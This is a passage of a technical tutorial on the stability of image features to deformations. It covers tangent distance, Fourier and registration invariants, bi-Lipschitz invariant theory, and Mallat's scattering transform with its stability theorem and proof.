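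For an image of norm 1, with ε = 0.5 and C = 2, the guaranteed range is 0.25. With 2^J = 16, this covers shifts of up to 4 pixels. With C = 50, it covers shifts of up to only 0.16 pixels, which is of little practical use.

No wave on a fixed pixel grid has a period below two pixels, so a horizontal shift by s changes a suitably interpolated image x by at most πs‖x‖. For 2^J = 16, the identity map, which keeps the raw pixels, therefore satisfies the Lipschitz condition for horizontal shifts with C = 16π ≈ 50. A feature map is better than raw pixels only if it has a smaller C for the same margin.

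The inequality also limits how small C can be. If some warp of size 0.1 turns a 4 of norm 1 into a clear 9, then C must be at least 10ε. No choice of features can make the guaranteed range larger than the smallest deformation that changes a label.

### Invariance, equivariance and noise

With J = ∞, a shift has size zero, so the condition requires the features to be exactly invariant to shifts. Bruna and Mallat use this version and note that it is much stronger than shift invariance, because it also limits the effect of warps. For instance, the magnitudes of an image's Fourier transform are exactly invariant to shifts but fail the condition for warps. With a finite J, shifts may change the features a little. Setting C = 0 would require exact invariance to every deformation the condition covers.

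Equivariance is a different property because it does not limit how far apart the feature vectors are before and after a warp. The identity map, for example, is equivariant to all warps, but no constant C satisfies the Lipschitz condition for it on the bumps.

Robustness to additive noise has a Lipschitz condition of its own:

‖Φ(x) − Φ(x′)‖ ≤ ‖x − x′‖ for all images x and x′.

Mallat calls such a map *nonexpansive*. The identity map is nonexpansive, so this property does not imply stability to deformations.

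Stability to deformations does not imply robustness to noise either. No diffeomorphism changes the maximum intensity of an image, so this feature satisfies the deformation condition with C = 0. But adding a narrow bright spike with arbitrarily small L2 norm can raise the maximum by any amount.

Mallat therefore requires both. If a new image is a warped copy of x plus some change e, so that x′ = L_τ x + e, the two bounds add up to

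‖Φ(x′) − Φ(x)‖ ≤ C (deformation size) ‖x‖ + ‖e‖.

The extra term covers changes that no warp can produce, such as occlusion. It measures these changes by ordinary pixel distance, so the bound is useful only when they are small.

### Tangent distance and tangent propagation

Researchers at AT&T Bell Laboratories linearised image transformations in pixel space in the early 1990s. In *Efficient Pattern Recognition Using a New Transformation Distance*, Simard, Le Cun and Denker replace the surface formed by all transformed copies of a digit with its tangent plane at the original image. The *tangent distance* between two images is the smallest distance between their tangent planes.

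To find a tangent direction, one can rotate the image by a tiny angle, subtract the original and divide by the angle. If the columns of L_E and L_P are the tangent directions of the images E and P, the squared tangent distance is the minimum of

‖E + L_E a − P − L_P b‖²

over the coefficient vectors a and b. This is an ordinary least-squares problem. Simard and his colleagues used seven directions for each digit: two for shifts, one each for rotation and scaling, two for squeezing and shearing, and one for the thickness of the lines.

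A later review by Simard, Le Cun and colleagues, *Transformation invariance in pattern recognition* (1998), reports error rates for classifiers that label a digit by finding the most similar training digits. On digits from US mail envelopes, using the tangent distance reduced the error from 5.7% to 2.5%, matching the error of two people who labelled the test set. On a larger collection with 60,000 training digits, it reduced the error from 2.4% to 1.1%, while a combination of neural networks reached 0.7%. The review attributes the tangent distance's smaller advantage to the larger training set, from which more sophisticated methods could learn some of the invariance.

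The tangent distance is designed to be invariant only to small transformations, so that a 6 stays far from a 9. In one test, a classifier compared a picture of a 3, shifted sideways by increasing amounts, with ten typical digits. With pixel distance, it confused the 3 with other digits once the shift exceeded 2 pixels, but with the tangent distance it still recognised the 3 at a shift of 5 pixels.

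As with the Gaussian bump, the range depends on how smooth the image is. Simard and colleagues say blurring is the most important factor in making the method work. For digits of 16 × 16 pixels, a Gaussian blur with a width of one pixel gave the best results. More blur closed the lower loop of some 5s, which the classifier then mistook for 6s. With enough computing power, they recommend extracting features, smoothing "shamelessly", and then computing the tangent distance. This is already close to linearising deformations in feature space.

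The limit on the number of transformations is more serious. A 16 × 16 pixel image is a point in a 256-dimensional space, where two planes with 128 independent directions each will generally intersect. The tangent distance between almost any two digits would then be zero. Simard and colleagues avoid this by adding a penalty, which they compare to springs, for moving far along the planes. The method still needs a list of transformations and must compute every image's tangent directions. The Lipschitz condition instead covers all displacement fields at once, and the classifier determines which directions to ignore.

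*Tangent propagation* uses the same directions to train a neural network. Simard, Victorri and colleagues, in *Tangent Prop*, add a penalty to the usual training error. For a network output G and tangent directions T₁, T₂ and so on, the penalty is proportional to

Σᵢ ‖G′(x) Tᵢ‖²,

summed over the training images, where G′(x) is the derivative of the output with respect to the pixels. It is zero when none of the listed transformations changes the output to first order. If G is a linear classifier on fixed, differentiable features, each term is the square of ⟨DTᵢ, w⟩, where D is now the derivative of the features with respect to the pixels. The penalty then pushes the weights towards being orthogonal to the directions in which the listed transformations move the features.

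The usual alternative was to train on distorted copies of the data. In a small test with one input and one output, the network had to learn a function with three flat stretches. Training with the penalty took 1,300 passes through the data, compared with 8,000 for training on extra points along the stretches, and was about ten times faster overall. The penalty also makes it unnecessary to choose how large the distortions should be. But because it only acts on the slope at the training images, it doesn't limit how much the output changes under a shift of a whole pixel, or for an image outside the training set.

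## Translation invariants that fail the condition

Features that ignore every shift are easy to construct, but most of the classical ones fail the Lipschitz condition, because a slight stretch can change them about as much as erasing the picture would. For exactly invariant features, the relevant deformation size is the one with J = ∞, in which a shift has size zero and a 5% stretch has size 0.05.

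### The Fourier modulus

The Fourier transform describes an image as a sum of waves. The wave with frequency ω has the coefficient

x̂(ω) = ∫ x(u) e^(−iω·u) du,

a complex number whose modulus gives the strength of the wave and whose phase gives its position. For an image shifted by c, substituting p = u − c gives

∫ x(u − c) e^(−iω·u) du = e^(−iω·c) ∫ x(p) e^(−iω·p) dp = e^(−iω·c) x̂(ω).

Translating an image x by c multiplies its Fourier transform x̂(ω) by e^(−iω·c). This factor has modulus 1, so it changes only the phases of x̂, and the features Φ(x) = |x̂| are exactly invariant to translation. With the usual normalisation they are also nonexpansive, because the moduli of two complex numbers differ by at most the distance between the numbers.

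The displacement field τ(u) = su stretches the image to x((1 − s)u), which turns a wave of frequency ξ into one of frequency (1 − s)ξ. To see the effect on the features, take a patch of stripes that fades out over about σ pixels:

x(u) = cos(ξu₁) exp(−|u|²/(2σ²)).

Its Fourier transform consists of two Gaussian bumps of width 1/σ, centred at the horizontal frequencies ξ and −ξ. The stretch moves each bump by sξ. The earlier formula for a shifted Gaussian bump, with width 1/σ and shift sξ, then gives a relative change in the features of

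√(2 − 2 exp(−(σsξ)²/4)),

which is close to σsξ/√2 when σsξ is small. The table uses σ = 20 and s = 5%, so each bump has a width of 0.05.

| Period of the stripes, in pixels | Frequency ξ | Distance each bump moves | Change in the features, relative to ‖x‖ | C must be at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | π/32 | 0.005 | 0.07 | 1.4 |
| 16 | π/8 | 0.020 | 0.28 | 5.5 |
| 8 | π/4 | 0.039 | 0.53 | 11 |
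| 4 | π/2 | 0.079 | 0.96 | 19 |

At 20 pixels from the centre, the stretch moves the stripes by one pixel, which is a quarter of a period for the finest stripes and 1/64 of a period for the coarsest. The stretch also widens the envelope, but the table does not include this effect. The widening alone would change the features by about 0.07‖x‖ at any frequency, so it does not affect the trend.

For small stretches, C must be at least σξ/√2. On the continuous plane ξ has no upper limit, so no single C works. Mallat derives the same growth for any smooth envelope that decays quickly. On a pixel grid ξ cannot exceed π, so a constant exists, but it grows with the width of the patch and is at least 44 for σ = 20.

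The Fourier transforms of this patch and the stretched patch are both positive everywhere, so taking the modulus changes neither. The stretch therefore changes the Fourier modulus exactly as much as it changes the pixel values.

The Fourier modulus also loses information that a classifier may need. Rotating a real-valued image by 180° replaces x̂(ω) with its complex conjugate, which has the same modulus. In a font where a 9 is a rotated 6, the two digits therefore have identical features.

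### Autocorrelation

The autocorrelation measures how well an image overlaps with copies of itself:

A(v) = ∫ x(u) x(u + v) du.

Shifting x by c shifts both factors, and the substitution p = u − c removes c, so A is invariant to translation. Its Fourier transform is |x̂|², so A contains the same information as the Fourier modulus and also fails to distinguish the 6 from the rotated 9.

Doubling the contrast of an image multiplies A by four but only doubles the right-hand side of the Lipschitz condition. In *Towards a bilipschitz invariant theory*, Cahill, Iverson and Mixon (2023) analyse this problem for another quadratic invariant, the matrix of all products of two entries of a vector x, which doesn't change when the sign of x is flipped. They solve it by dividing by ‖x‖, and the same division works for A.

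Stretching the patch still changes its autocorrelation, A. This is a pattern of stripes with the same period as the patch but a wider envelope, about 28 pixels instead of 20. The stretch moves stripes further the further they are from the centre, so the 5% stretch changes A by 10% of its norm at a period of 64 pixels and by 119% at a period of 4.

### Registration

Another way to remove shifts is to move each image to a standard position before comparing it with others. This is called *registration* or, for general groups, *canonicalisation*. Shifted copies of an image all become the same picture, which, unlike the Fourier modulus, keeps everything except the original position.

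Suppose the rule centres the brightest point of an image. If an image x has two small spots 40 pixels apart, with brightness 1.00 and 0.99, the rule centres the first spot. Raising the second spot's brightness to 1.01 changes x by 1.4% of its norm, but the rule now centres the second spot, which shifts the registered image by 40 pixels. The registered image changes by about ‖x‖, roughly 70 times as much as x did.

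Using the centre of mass avoids this jump, as long as the total brightness is not close to zero. But the result is still made of raw pixels, and Mallat notes that such invariants also fail the condition for deformations. No choice of position can help, as the patch of stripes shows. The patch and its stretched copy both have positive Fourier transforms, so they overlap most when neither is shifted. With a period of 4 pixels, their registered versions are therefore at least 0.96‖x‖ apart under any rule for choosing the position.

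For some groups, such as the whole-number shifts of the real line, every rule for choosing representatives has jumps. In this example, the rule must assign to each number t a representative that differs from t by a whole number. It must also give 0 and 1 the same representative, because they are shifted copies of each other. But if the representative varied continuously with t, its difference from t would stay constant, so the representatives of 0 and 1 would differ by 1.

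*Equivariant Frames and the Impossibility of Continuous Canonicalization* (Dym, Lawrence and Siegel, 2024) proves similar results for clouds of points. No continuous rule can rotate every cloud of n points in d dimensions to a standard orientation when n is at least d and d is at least 2. For example, a rule could rotate a two-dimensional cloud until its first point lies on the positive horizontal axis. If that point moves from just right of the origin to just left of it, the rotated cloud turns by 180°. There is also no continuous rule for putting two or more points in a standard order in two or more dimensions.

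Subtracting the position of the first point is a continuous registration rule for translations of a point cloud, but images have no first point. If content that leaves on one side returns on the other, the theorem on rotations also applies to images. An example is the set of pictures with one horizontal wave in the top half and another in the bottom half, each with one period across the width. A sideways shift advances both phases by the same angle, just as a rotation turns two points in the plane, so these pictures have no continuous registration rule.

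Dym and colleagues avoid the jumps by averaging a network's output over several standard positions, with weights that fall to zero before a position becomes ambiguous. They tested this on MNIST digits converted to 100 points in random order. A network with no invariance classified 25.5% correctly. Sorting the points from left to right, a discontinuous rule, raised accuracy to 85.6%. The two weighted averages reached 88.4% and 88.7% with 25 samples per digit, but only about 75% with one sample.

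Other researchers have kept a single standard position. In *Adaptive Canonicalization with Application to Invariant Anisotropic Geometric Networks* (2025), the chosen rotation depends on the network as well as the image. *LexiCan* (2026) describes a rule that gives every point cloud, even a symmetric one, an exact representative. *When and How to Canonize* (2026) measures the size of a dataset by the number of small balls needed to cover it. It proves that after registration this number is at most the ideal number multiplied by the size of the group, so a poor rule does limited harm when the group is small.

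### Averaging over positions

The total intensity over the whole plane is both invariant to shifts and stable. A warp changes the total only by changing the area that each detail covers. For instance, the 5% stretch multiplies every area by 1/0.95², so the total rises by 10.8% however fine the stripes are. For images in a frame of area a and warps with ‖∇τ‖∞ up to 1/2, the condition holds with C = 6√a.

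However, this leaves a single number, and other linear invariants add no information. If ⟨x, w⟩ is the same for all shifted copies of every image x, then w must be unchanged by every shift. So w is constant, and ⟨x, w⟩ is a multiple of the total intensity.

Applying a non-linear function before averaging preserves more information. In *On Invariance and Selectivity in Representation Learning*, Anselmi, Rosasco and Poggio (2015) average non-linear functions of the overlap between an image and transformed copies of a template. They prove that, for compact groups, which include rotations and wrap-around shifts, such averages can distinguish all orbits. But the theorem gives no lower bound on the distance between the features of different orbits.

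One can also average over a limited neighbourhood. Let A_J x be the image blurred by a Gaussian window of width 2^J. This multiplies the strength of each wave of frequency ω by exp(−(2^J|ω|)²/2). A shift by c changes the coefficient of that wave by at most |ω||c| times its size, so after blurring the change is at most

|c| |ω| exp(−(2^J|ω|)²/2) ≤ 0.61 · 2^(−J)|c|

times the size of the original coefficient. The blurred image therefore satisfies the condition for shifts with C = 0.61, compared with about 50 for raw pixels when 2^J = 16. General warps also move each point by a distance that is small compared with the window, and they change the area of each detail in proportion to ‖∇τ‖∞. Both effects fit the two terms of the deformation size.

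The next table gives the fraction of a wave's strength that remains after blurring.

| Period of the wave, in pixels | 2^J = 4 | 2^J = 16 | 2^J = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 0.995 | 0.93 | 0.29 |
| 64 | 0.93 | 0.29 | below 0.001 |
| 32 | 0.73 | 0.007 | below 0.001 |
| 16 | 0.29 | below 0.001 | below 0.001 |
| 8 | 0.007 | below 0.001 | below 0.001 |

Averaging at scale 2^J = 16 almost removes stripes with a period of 32 pixels or less. Samples spaced 16 pixels apart then capture nearly everything that remains, so a 256 × 256 image shrinks from 65,536 numbers to 256. Fine vertical stripes, fine horizontal stripes and plain grey look the same after averaging, which is why Mallat filters the image with wavelets first.

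### Preserving the distances between orbits

Since 2022, mathematicians have studied invariants that also keep different orbits well apart. The distance between two orbits is the smallest distance between their members:

d([x], [y]) = inf ‖x − g.y‖ over all g in the group.

An invariant Φ is *bi-Lipschitz* if there are constants 0 < α ≤ β such that

α d([x], [y]) ≤ ‖Φ(x) − Φ(y)‖ ≤ β d([x], [y]) for all x and y.

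The smallest possible ratio β/α is its *distortion*. A distortion of 1 means that Φ preserves all distances up to a common scale.

*Group-invariant max filtering* (Cahill, Iverson and colleagues, 2022) proposes sliding a template over the image and recording the largest overlap. For other groups, one applies every transformation in the group to the template instead of sliding it. For a finite group and images of d numbers, the paper proves that 2d generic templates distinguish all orbits, and that a large enough random set of templates gives a bi-Lipschitz map with high probability. *Injectivity, stability, and positive definiteness of max filtering* (2022) shows that 2d generic templates also suffice for infinite groups with closed orbits.

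*G-Invariant Representations using Coorbits* (2023) proves that for finite groups, any set of max filters is bi-Lipschitz if it distinguishes all orbits. *Distortion of Random Max Filters over Reflection Groups* (2026) shows the same for every continuous, piecewise linear invariant whose output doubles when the input doubles, including invariant ReLU networks without bias terms. It was still open in 2025 whether the max filter result holds for all compact infinite groups, according to *Estimating the Euclidean distortion of an orbit space* by Blum-Smith, Derksen and colleagues.

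The best general bound on distortion in that review, for a group with m members, is 4e^(3/2) m^(5/2) √(ln(em)), which is about 850 million for the 784 wrap-around shifts of a 28 × 28 picture. Some groups allow much lower distortion. *Approximation theorems in bilipschitz invariant theory* (Cahill, Iverson and colleagues, 2026) shows that for three classes of groups, applying a linear map after the max filters brings the distortion arbitrarily close to the minimum. If the only symmetry is a change of sign, the best max filters alone have a distortion of 1.66, and the linear map lowers this almost to √2 ≈ 1.41.

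Preserving the distances between orbits also creates kinks. The function t² distinguishes every pair {t, −t} from every other, but near zero its values are much closer together than the points are. The function |t| preserves the distances between pairs but has a kink at zero. Cahill and colleagues proved in 2023 that, for a finite group, a bi-Lipschitz invariant cannot be differentiable, as a function of the pixels, at any image that some non-trivial member of the group leaves unchanged. For wrap-around shifts, such images include every repeating pattern.

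They also asked whether infinite sequences modulo shifts have any bi-Lipschitz invariant, but could only show that its distortion would be at least 1.3. *A sphere obstruction for the Hilbert shift quotient* (2026) proves that they have none, even with infinitely many features. The proof places flat tori, higher-dimensional versions of a wrap-around screen, among the orbits of shifted signals with almost no distortion. Some tori of high dimension n need a distortion of order √n. Inequalities that Cahill and colleagues had already proved then imply that images on the whole plane have no bi-Lipschitz translation invariant either, and that the smallest distortion for wrap-around signals of n values grows without limit as n increases.

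Even if such an invariant existed on the plane, it would fail the deformation condition. The patch of stripes and its stretched copy stay far apart however one shifts them, so by the lower bound their features would be far apart too. For small stretches this requires C ≥ ασξ/√2, and the right-hand side again has no upper limit.

A single max filter can still be stable, depending on its template. With a cosine template as wide as a wrap-around image, it gives exactly the Fourier modulus at that frequency. But Cahill and colleagues proved in 2022 that a max filter with a smooth, quickly decaying template satisfies the deformation condition with J = ∞, for deformation gradients up to 1/2 and a constant C that depends on the template. The filter takes the maximum of a map of the overlaps between the image and the template at each position. Warping this map moves its maximum without changing the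 value. The filter's output changes only because warping the image before comparing it with the template gives a slightly different map from warping afterwards, and this difference is small when the template is local. *Transversal Pooling Neural Networks* (King, Mixon and colleagues, 2026) uses the maximum over a limited range of transformations, so that larger ones can still affect the features.

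### Stability, invariance and separation together

For recognition, the features have to meet the Lipschitz condition, which includes near-invariance to shifts well below 2^J, and keep a margin only between images with different labels. They do not have to preserve all distances between orbits. The stretched stripes have the same label as the originals, so they no longer rule out a solution.

Stripes with periods of 4 and 4.2 pixels should then have nearly the same features, and both should differ clearly from plain grey. The Fourier modulus separates the stripes from grey, but it puts the two sets of stripes almost as far from each other as they are from grey. Averaging over 16 pixels brings the two sets together, but it also turns both grey.

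## A feature map that meets the condition: wavelets, modulus and averaging

Averaging erases fine stripes because they alternate above and below mid-grey many times within the window. Before averaging, the *scattering transform* repeatedly filters with wavelets and takes the modulus, which turns these rapid oscillations into slowly varying measurements of their strength. Mallat proved in 2012 that the resulting features satisfy the Lipschitz condition, apart from a logarithmic factor and a second-derivative term.

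### Filters that tolerate stretching

Each wavelet is a short burst of oscillation with zero average. Bruna and Mallat use the Morlet wavelet,

ψ(u) = C₁ (e^(iξu₁) − C₂) exp(−|u|²/(2σ²)),

with ξ = 3π/4 and σ = 0.85, where the constant C₂ makes the average zero. Enlarging this wavelet by factors of 2^j and rotating it gives a family of filters ψ_λ, where λ stands for a scale and a direction. The convolution

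(x ⋆ ψ_λ)(u) = ∫ x(v) ψ_λ(u − v) dv

has a large modulus wherever x oscillates at that scale and in that direction.

All the wavelets contain the same number of oscillations, so doubling a wavelet's width halves both its centre frequency and its bandwidth, the range of frequencies to which it responds. A stretch by a fraction s shifts a frequency ω by sω. Since the shift and the bandwidth are both proportional to frequency, the shift is the same fraction of the bandwidth at every scale. A 5% stretch changes the Morlet wavelet by 11% of its norm at every scale. Stretching the earlier patch of stripes changed its Fourier modulus more at higher frequencies, because the patch had the same width, and hence the same bandwidth, at every period.

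The wavelet transform W consists of the convolutions x ⋆ ψ_λ for all scales below 2^J, together with the blurred image A_J x = x ⋆ φ_J, which covers the remaining low frequencies. Suppose the filters satisfy

|φ̂_J(ω)|² + ½ Σ_λ (|ψ̂_λ(ω)|² + |ψ̂_λ(−ω)|²) = 1

at every frequency. Then W preserves the norm, meaning that ‖A_J x‖² + Σ_λ ‖x ⋆ ψ_λ‖² = ‖x‖². The Morlet family does so only approximately, and its sum lies between 0.75 and 1.

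### Why the features need a non-linearity

Wavelet coefficients are equivariant to shifts, so something still has to make them invariant. Averaging them over the whole plane gives

∫ (x ⋆ ψ_λ)(u) du = (∫ x(u) du)(∫ ψ_λ(u) du) = 0,

whatever the image. No other linear operation works either, because every linear shift invariant is a multiple of this total. Averaging over a window of width 2^J also gives nearly zero for wavelets much finer than the window. A non-linear operation M therefore has to come between the filter and the average.

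Some choices of M fail the condition. For example, M could multiply x ⋆ ψ_λ by a wave that cancels its oscillation, with the phase adjusted so that M commutes with shifts. Mallat shows that the average is then proportional to the Fourier modulus at the wavelet's centre frequency, which does not meet the condition. This M does not commute with stretches. However small the stretch, applying it before M rather than after can change the result by twice the norm of the input.

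Mallat therefore requires M to commute with every warp, so that M(L_τ z) = L_τ(Mz). This forces M to act pointwise, meaning that its output at u depends only on z(u). Roughly, this is because a warp that fixes u can magnify a tiny neighbourhood of u until most of the picture has values close to z(u), without changing M's output at u. Sergeant-Perthuis and Maier (2022), in *On Non-Linear operators for Geometric Deep Learning*, prove the corresponding result for curved surfaces and other manifolds. For vector fields instead of intensities, they find that the only operators that commute with all warps multiply the field by a constant.

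The second requirement is that M preserve the norm and never increase distances. Bruna and Mallat conclude that M must then be the modulus, up to a constant phase. But the identity map also meets these requirements, so their conclusion needs the further condition that the averages not vanish. The 2012 paper gives a better reason to choose the modulus. Among pointwise operations that preserve the size of each value, the modulus gives the smoothest result because it removes all variation in phase.

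### How the modulus lowers frequencies

A complex wavelet coefficient is a rapid oscillation multiplied by a slowly varying envelope, and the modulus keeps only the size of the envelope. For a single grating, the envelope is nearly constant. Suppose instead that x is the sum of two gratings with periods of 4 and 5 pixels, the second half as strong as the first. If a wavelet responds equally to both, the modulus is proportional to

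½ |1 + ½ e^(iδu₁)|,

where δ is the difference between the two frequencies. It varies between 0.75 and 0.25 with a period of 20 pixels, so the fast waves have produced a slow one. This is the same effect as the beat between two musical notes of similar pitch.

The wavelet has to be complex for this to work well. A real wavelet's output crosses zero in every oscillation, and its modulus has a kink at each crossing, which brings back high frequencies.

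### First- and second-order coefficients

The *first-order* scattering coefficients are local averages of the modulus:

S[λ]x = |x ⋆ ψ_λ| ⋆ φ_J.

These coefficients distinguish the stripes from plain grey, which averaging alone could not do. At a period of 4 pixels, the two finest Morlet wavelets that point across the stripes give coefficients of 0.76 and 0.81, where 1 is the response to a wave at the wavelet's centre frequency. At a period of 4.2 pixels, they give 0.72 and 0.87. Plain grey gives zero for both. The two sets of stripes therefore have similar coefficients, far from those of grey, as a classifier needs.

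For suitable wavelets, first-order coefficients closely resemble SIFT, a widely used image descriptor that records the strength of local brightness gradients in eight directions. Mallat writes that such features dominated image classification until 2010. Averaging discards information about how the modulus varies within the window, so designers kept the windows small, around 16 × 16 pixels, and the features missed larger structures.

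The scattering transform recovers the lost variation by treating each modulus image as a new input. *Second-order* coefficients filter it with another wavelet, take the modulus again and then average:

S[λ₁, λ₂]x = ||x ⋆ ψ_λ₁| ⋆ ψ_λ₂| ⋆ φ_J.

In the two-grating example, averaging over a 16-pixel window removes the beat from the first-order coefficients, but a second wavelet tuned to a period of about 20 pixels detects it. Second-order coefficients thus measure how fine detail is arranged over larger distances. Repeating the same step gives coefficients of any higher order, and the blurred image is order zero.

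A modulus image contains mostly lower frequencies than the wavelet that produced it, so only coarser second wavelets are needed. With six directions and a window of 2^J = 16 pixels, each position has one coefficient of order zero, 24 of order one and 216 of order two. Sampling them every 16 pixels turns a 256 × 256 image into 61,696 numbers, slightly fewer than its 65,536 pixels. With 2^J = 64 and sampling every 64 pixels, the total is 9,232.

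Bruna and Mallat measured how much each order contributes to the squared norm in photographs from the Caltech-101 collection. The table gives average percentages for images normalised to zero mean.

| Order | 2^J = 4 | 2^J = 16 | 2^J = 64 | 2^J = 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 87.6 | 61.5 | 26.2 | 0 |
| 1 | 12.0 | 33.9 | 57.0 | 73.4 |
| 2 | 0.35 | 4.1 | 14.4 | 22.0 |
| 3 | – | 0.16 | 1.5 | 3.6 |

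Most applications stop at order two. This loses almost nothing for small windows, but nearly 4% of the squared norm for the largest.

Bruna and Mallat also compared two textures with the same Fourier power spectrum, one a photograph and the other random noise. They took the squared distance between the photograph's coefficients and the average coefficients of the noise, then divided it by the variance of the noise coefficients. A ratio of 1 means the textures are indistinguishable. The ratio was 1 for first-order coefficients and 5 for second-order ones.

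Mallat also tested the coefficients visually by reconstructing images from them. He started from random noise and adjusted it until its first- and second-order coefficients matched those of a given image, using a window as wide as the image. For an image 256 pixels wide and eight directions, this meant matching about 2,000 numbers. The reconstructed textures kept much of their geometry, including the filaments of a turbulent fluid, whereas first-order coefficients alone can reproduce only images that resemble Gaussian noise. The method recovered one picture with very few large wavelet coefficients almost perfectly, apart from a random shift, but it lost the patterns needed to recognise a motorcycle in a photograph.

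Some losses affect every order. Rotating an image by 180° rotates each of its modulus images without changing their values. If the average covers the whole plane, a 6 therefore has the same coefficients as a 9 made by turning it upside down, just as the two have the same Fourier moduli. Averaging over a smaller window can distinguish them because it preserves information about where the coefficients are large.

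### The stability theorem

Write S for the whole scattering transform and Uₙx for all the modulus images after n rounds of filtering and modulus, with U₀x = x. Theorem 2.12 of the 2012 paper applies to displacement fields with continuous second derivatives and a largest gradient of at most 1/2. If the filters preserve the norm, there is a constant C such that

‖S(L_τ x) − Sx‖ ≤ C (‖U₀x‖ + ‖U₁x‖ + ‖U₂x‖ + …) K(τ)

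for every image x for which the sum is finite, where

K(τ) = 2^(−J)‖τ‖∞ + ‖∇τ‖∞ max(log(‖Δτ‖∞/‖∇τ‖∞), 1) + ‖Hτ‖∞.

The sum in brackets, which Mallat calls a mixed scattering norm, adds up what enters each layer of the transform. No layer increases the norm, so a transform with m layers has a sum of at most m‖x‖, and the bound becomes

‖S(L_τ x) − Sx‖ ≤ C m ‖x‖ K(τ).

Here order zero counts as a layer, so m = 3 for a transform that stops at order two.

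The first and last terms of K(τ) are the displacement and second-derivative terms introduced earlier. The middle term is the gradient multiplied by a logarithm, where ‖Δτ‖∞ is the largest difference between the displacements of any two points. For the sine field with a period of 32 pixels, the displacements differ by up to 4 pixels and the gradient is 0.39, so the natural logarithm is 2.3. With 2^J = 16,

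K(τ) = 0.125 + 0.91 + 0.08 = 1.11,

about twice the two-term size of 0.52. For images inside a fixed region of the plane, the logarithm is at most a constant that depends on the region. The displacement term is also unnecessary when 2^J is at least ‖τ‖∞/‖∇τ‖∞, because it is then no larger than the gradient. For this sine field, that takes a window of only 5 pixels.

With a fixed number of layers, the scattering transform therefore satisfies the Lipschitz condition with the constant Cm and the two extra pieces in K(τ). Mallat does not compute C, so we cannot tell from the theorem alone how many pixels of displacement a particular classifier can tolerate.

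### The proof

Comparing S(L_τ x) directly with Sx is difficult, so Mallat puts a third object between them: L_τ(Sx), the features of the original image, warped in the same way as the image. Then

S(L_τ x) − Sx = [L_τ(Sx) − Sx] + [S(L_τ x) − L_τ(Sx)].

The first bracket measures how much a warp changes features that are already blurred. The second is the *commutator*, the difference between warping before and after computing the features. The commutator is zero for a pure shift because every step of the transform commutes with shifts.

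Every feature image is a modulus image z blurred by the window φ_J, so the first bracket consists of terms

∫ [φ_J(u − τ(u) − v) − φ_J(u − v)] z(v) dv.

The warp moves the window by τ(u). A window of width 2^J has a slope proportional to 2^(−J), so integrating the absolute difference over v gives at most 2^(−J)‖τ‖∞‖∇φ‖₁, where φ is the window for J = 0. Integrating over u can give up to four times as much, because the warp changes areas. *Schur's lemma* states that an integral operator multiplies the L2 norm by at most B if the absolute value of its kernel integrates to at most B over each variable. For a Gaussian window, the resulting bound is 5 × 2^(−J)‖τ‖∞ times the norm of z. The constant 5 is loose, since the true value for pure shifts is 0.61.

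The commutator starts with a single layer. The modulus acts pointwise, so |L_τ z| = L_τ|z|, and it does not increase distances. Therefore

‖ |W L_τ x| − L_τ|W x| ‖ ≤ ‖W L_τ x − L_τ W x‖.

Only the commutator of the linear wavelet transform remains, and this is where the requirement that M commute with warps pays off.

For one wavelet, exchanging the order of warping and filtering is equivalent to replacing ψ_λ(u − v) by

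ψ_λ(u − v − [τ(u) − τ(v)])

and multiplying by a factor for the change in area. The displacement inside the wavelet is now a difference, τ(u) − τ(v), which is at most ‖∇τ‖∞|u − v|. For points within the width of the wavelet, it is at most a fraction ‖∇τ‖∞ of that width. Each wavelet therefore contributes an error of order ‖∇τ‖∞, whether it is 2 pixels wide or 200.

Adding up the errors over infinitely many scales is harder, and Mallat divides the scales into three ranges. For very wide wavelets, the difference in displacement can't exceed ‖Δτ‖∞, which shrinks relative to the width, so their errors add up to a multiple of ‖∇τ‖∞. In the middle range, each doubling of the width adds an error of up to ‖∇τ‖∞, and the number of doublings gives the logarithm. For wavelets narrower than one unit of length, the error of the linear approximation adds the ‖Hτ‖∞ term. Because wavelets have zero average,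 the linear parts at different scales hardly interact, so their combined error does not grow with the number of scales.

The last two ranges meet at one unit of length, so the logarithm also depends on the unit. Changing from pixels to image widths shrinks the logarithm and increases the second-derivative term. On a pixel grid with J scales, adding the separate bounds would give a factor of J, and Mallat notes that max(J, 1) can replace the logarithm.

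It remains to pass the bound through several layers. Let V denote one round of filtering and modulus. For two rounds, the triangle inequality gives

‖V V L_τ x − L_τ V V x‖ ≤ ‖V(V L_τ x) − V(L_τ V x)‖ + ‖V L_τ(Vx) − L_τ V(Vx)‖.

Since V does not increase distances, the first term on the right is at most ‖V L_τ x − L_τ V x‖, the error of a single layer acting on x. The second term is the error of a single layer acting on Vx. Each further layer adds one such error, proportional to the norm of its input, and later layers do not amplify earlier errors. Adding these errors gives the sum ‖U₀x‖ + ‖U₁x‖ + … in the theorem. In his appendix, Mallat writes this step as an exact identity, which would require V to be linear, but the inequality gives the same bound.

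The argument uses very little about the modulus. *On Generalizations of the Nonwindowed Scattering Transform* (Chua, Hirn and Little, 2022) states that its stability proofs still work if any operation that does not increase distances replaces the modulus. The paper studies a version without a window, which replaces the local average with the integral of |z|^q over the whole plane, raised to the power 1/q. The resulting features are exactly invariant to shifts. The paper proves stability to general smooth deformations for 1 < q ≤ 2, but only to stretches for q = 1, the plain average of the modulus.

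### Linearisation made explicit

Theorem 2.16 states which linear function approximates the change in the features:

S(L_τ x)(u) − Sx(u) ≈ −τ(u)·∇Sx(u).

Each feature image changes by its own slope multiplied by the local displacement, as if the warp moved it. The error bound is the same as in Theorem 2.12, except that 2^(−2J)‖τ‖∞² replaces 2^(−J)‖τ‖∞. For a displacement of 2 pixels and a 16-pixel window, this term falls from 0.125 to 0.016. Only the averaging part of the proof changes, which now expands the window φ_J to second order.

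This approximation has an error bound that is uniform over all images with a given scattering norm and all deformations with a given K(τ), unlike the derivative that follows from the Lipschitz condition. But the bound contains ‖∇τ‖∞ to the first power, so the theorem linearises the effect of moving points and leaves the effect of stretching in the error. The approximation is useful when points move together over distances larger than the window. For the sine field with a period of 256 pixels, the gradient is 0.05, compared with a displacement term of 0.125. With a period of 32 pixels, the gradient is 0.39, and the error bound may well exceed the predicted change.

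When the approximation is good, one can use it in reverse to find the displacement between two images. At each position u, every feature gives one equation for the two coordinates of τ(u). Suppose one feature has the slope (0.02, 0) per pixel and changes by −0.04, while another has the slope (0.01, 0.03) and changes by +0.01. The first equation gives a horizontal displacement of 2 pixels, and the second then gives a vertical displacement of −1 pixel. With 241 features at each position, one would look for the displacement that best fits all the equations. Mallat suggests using this to estimate motion between consecutive video frames.

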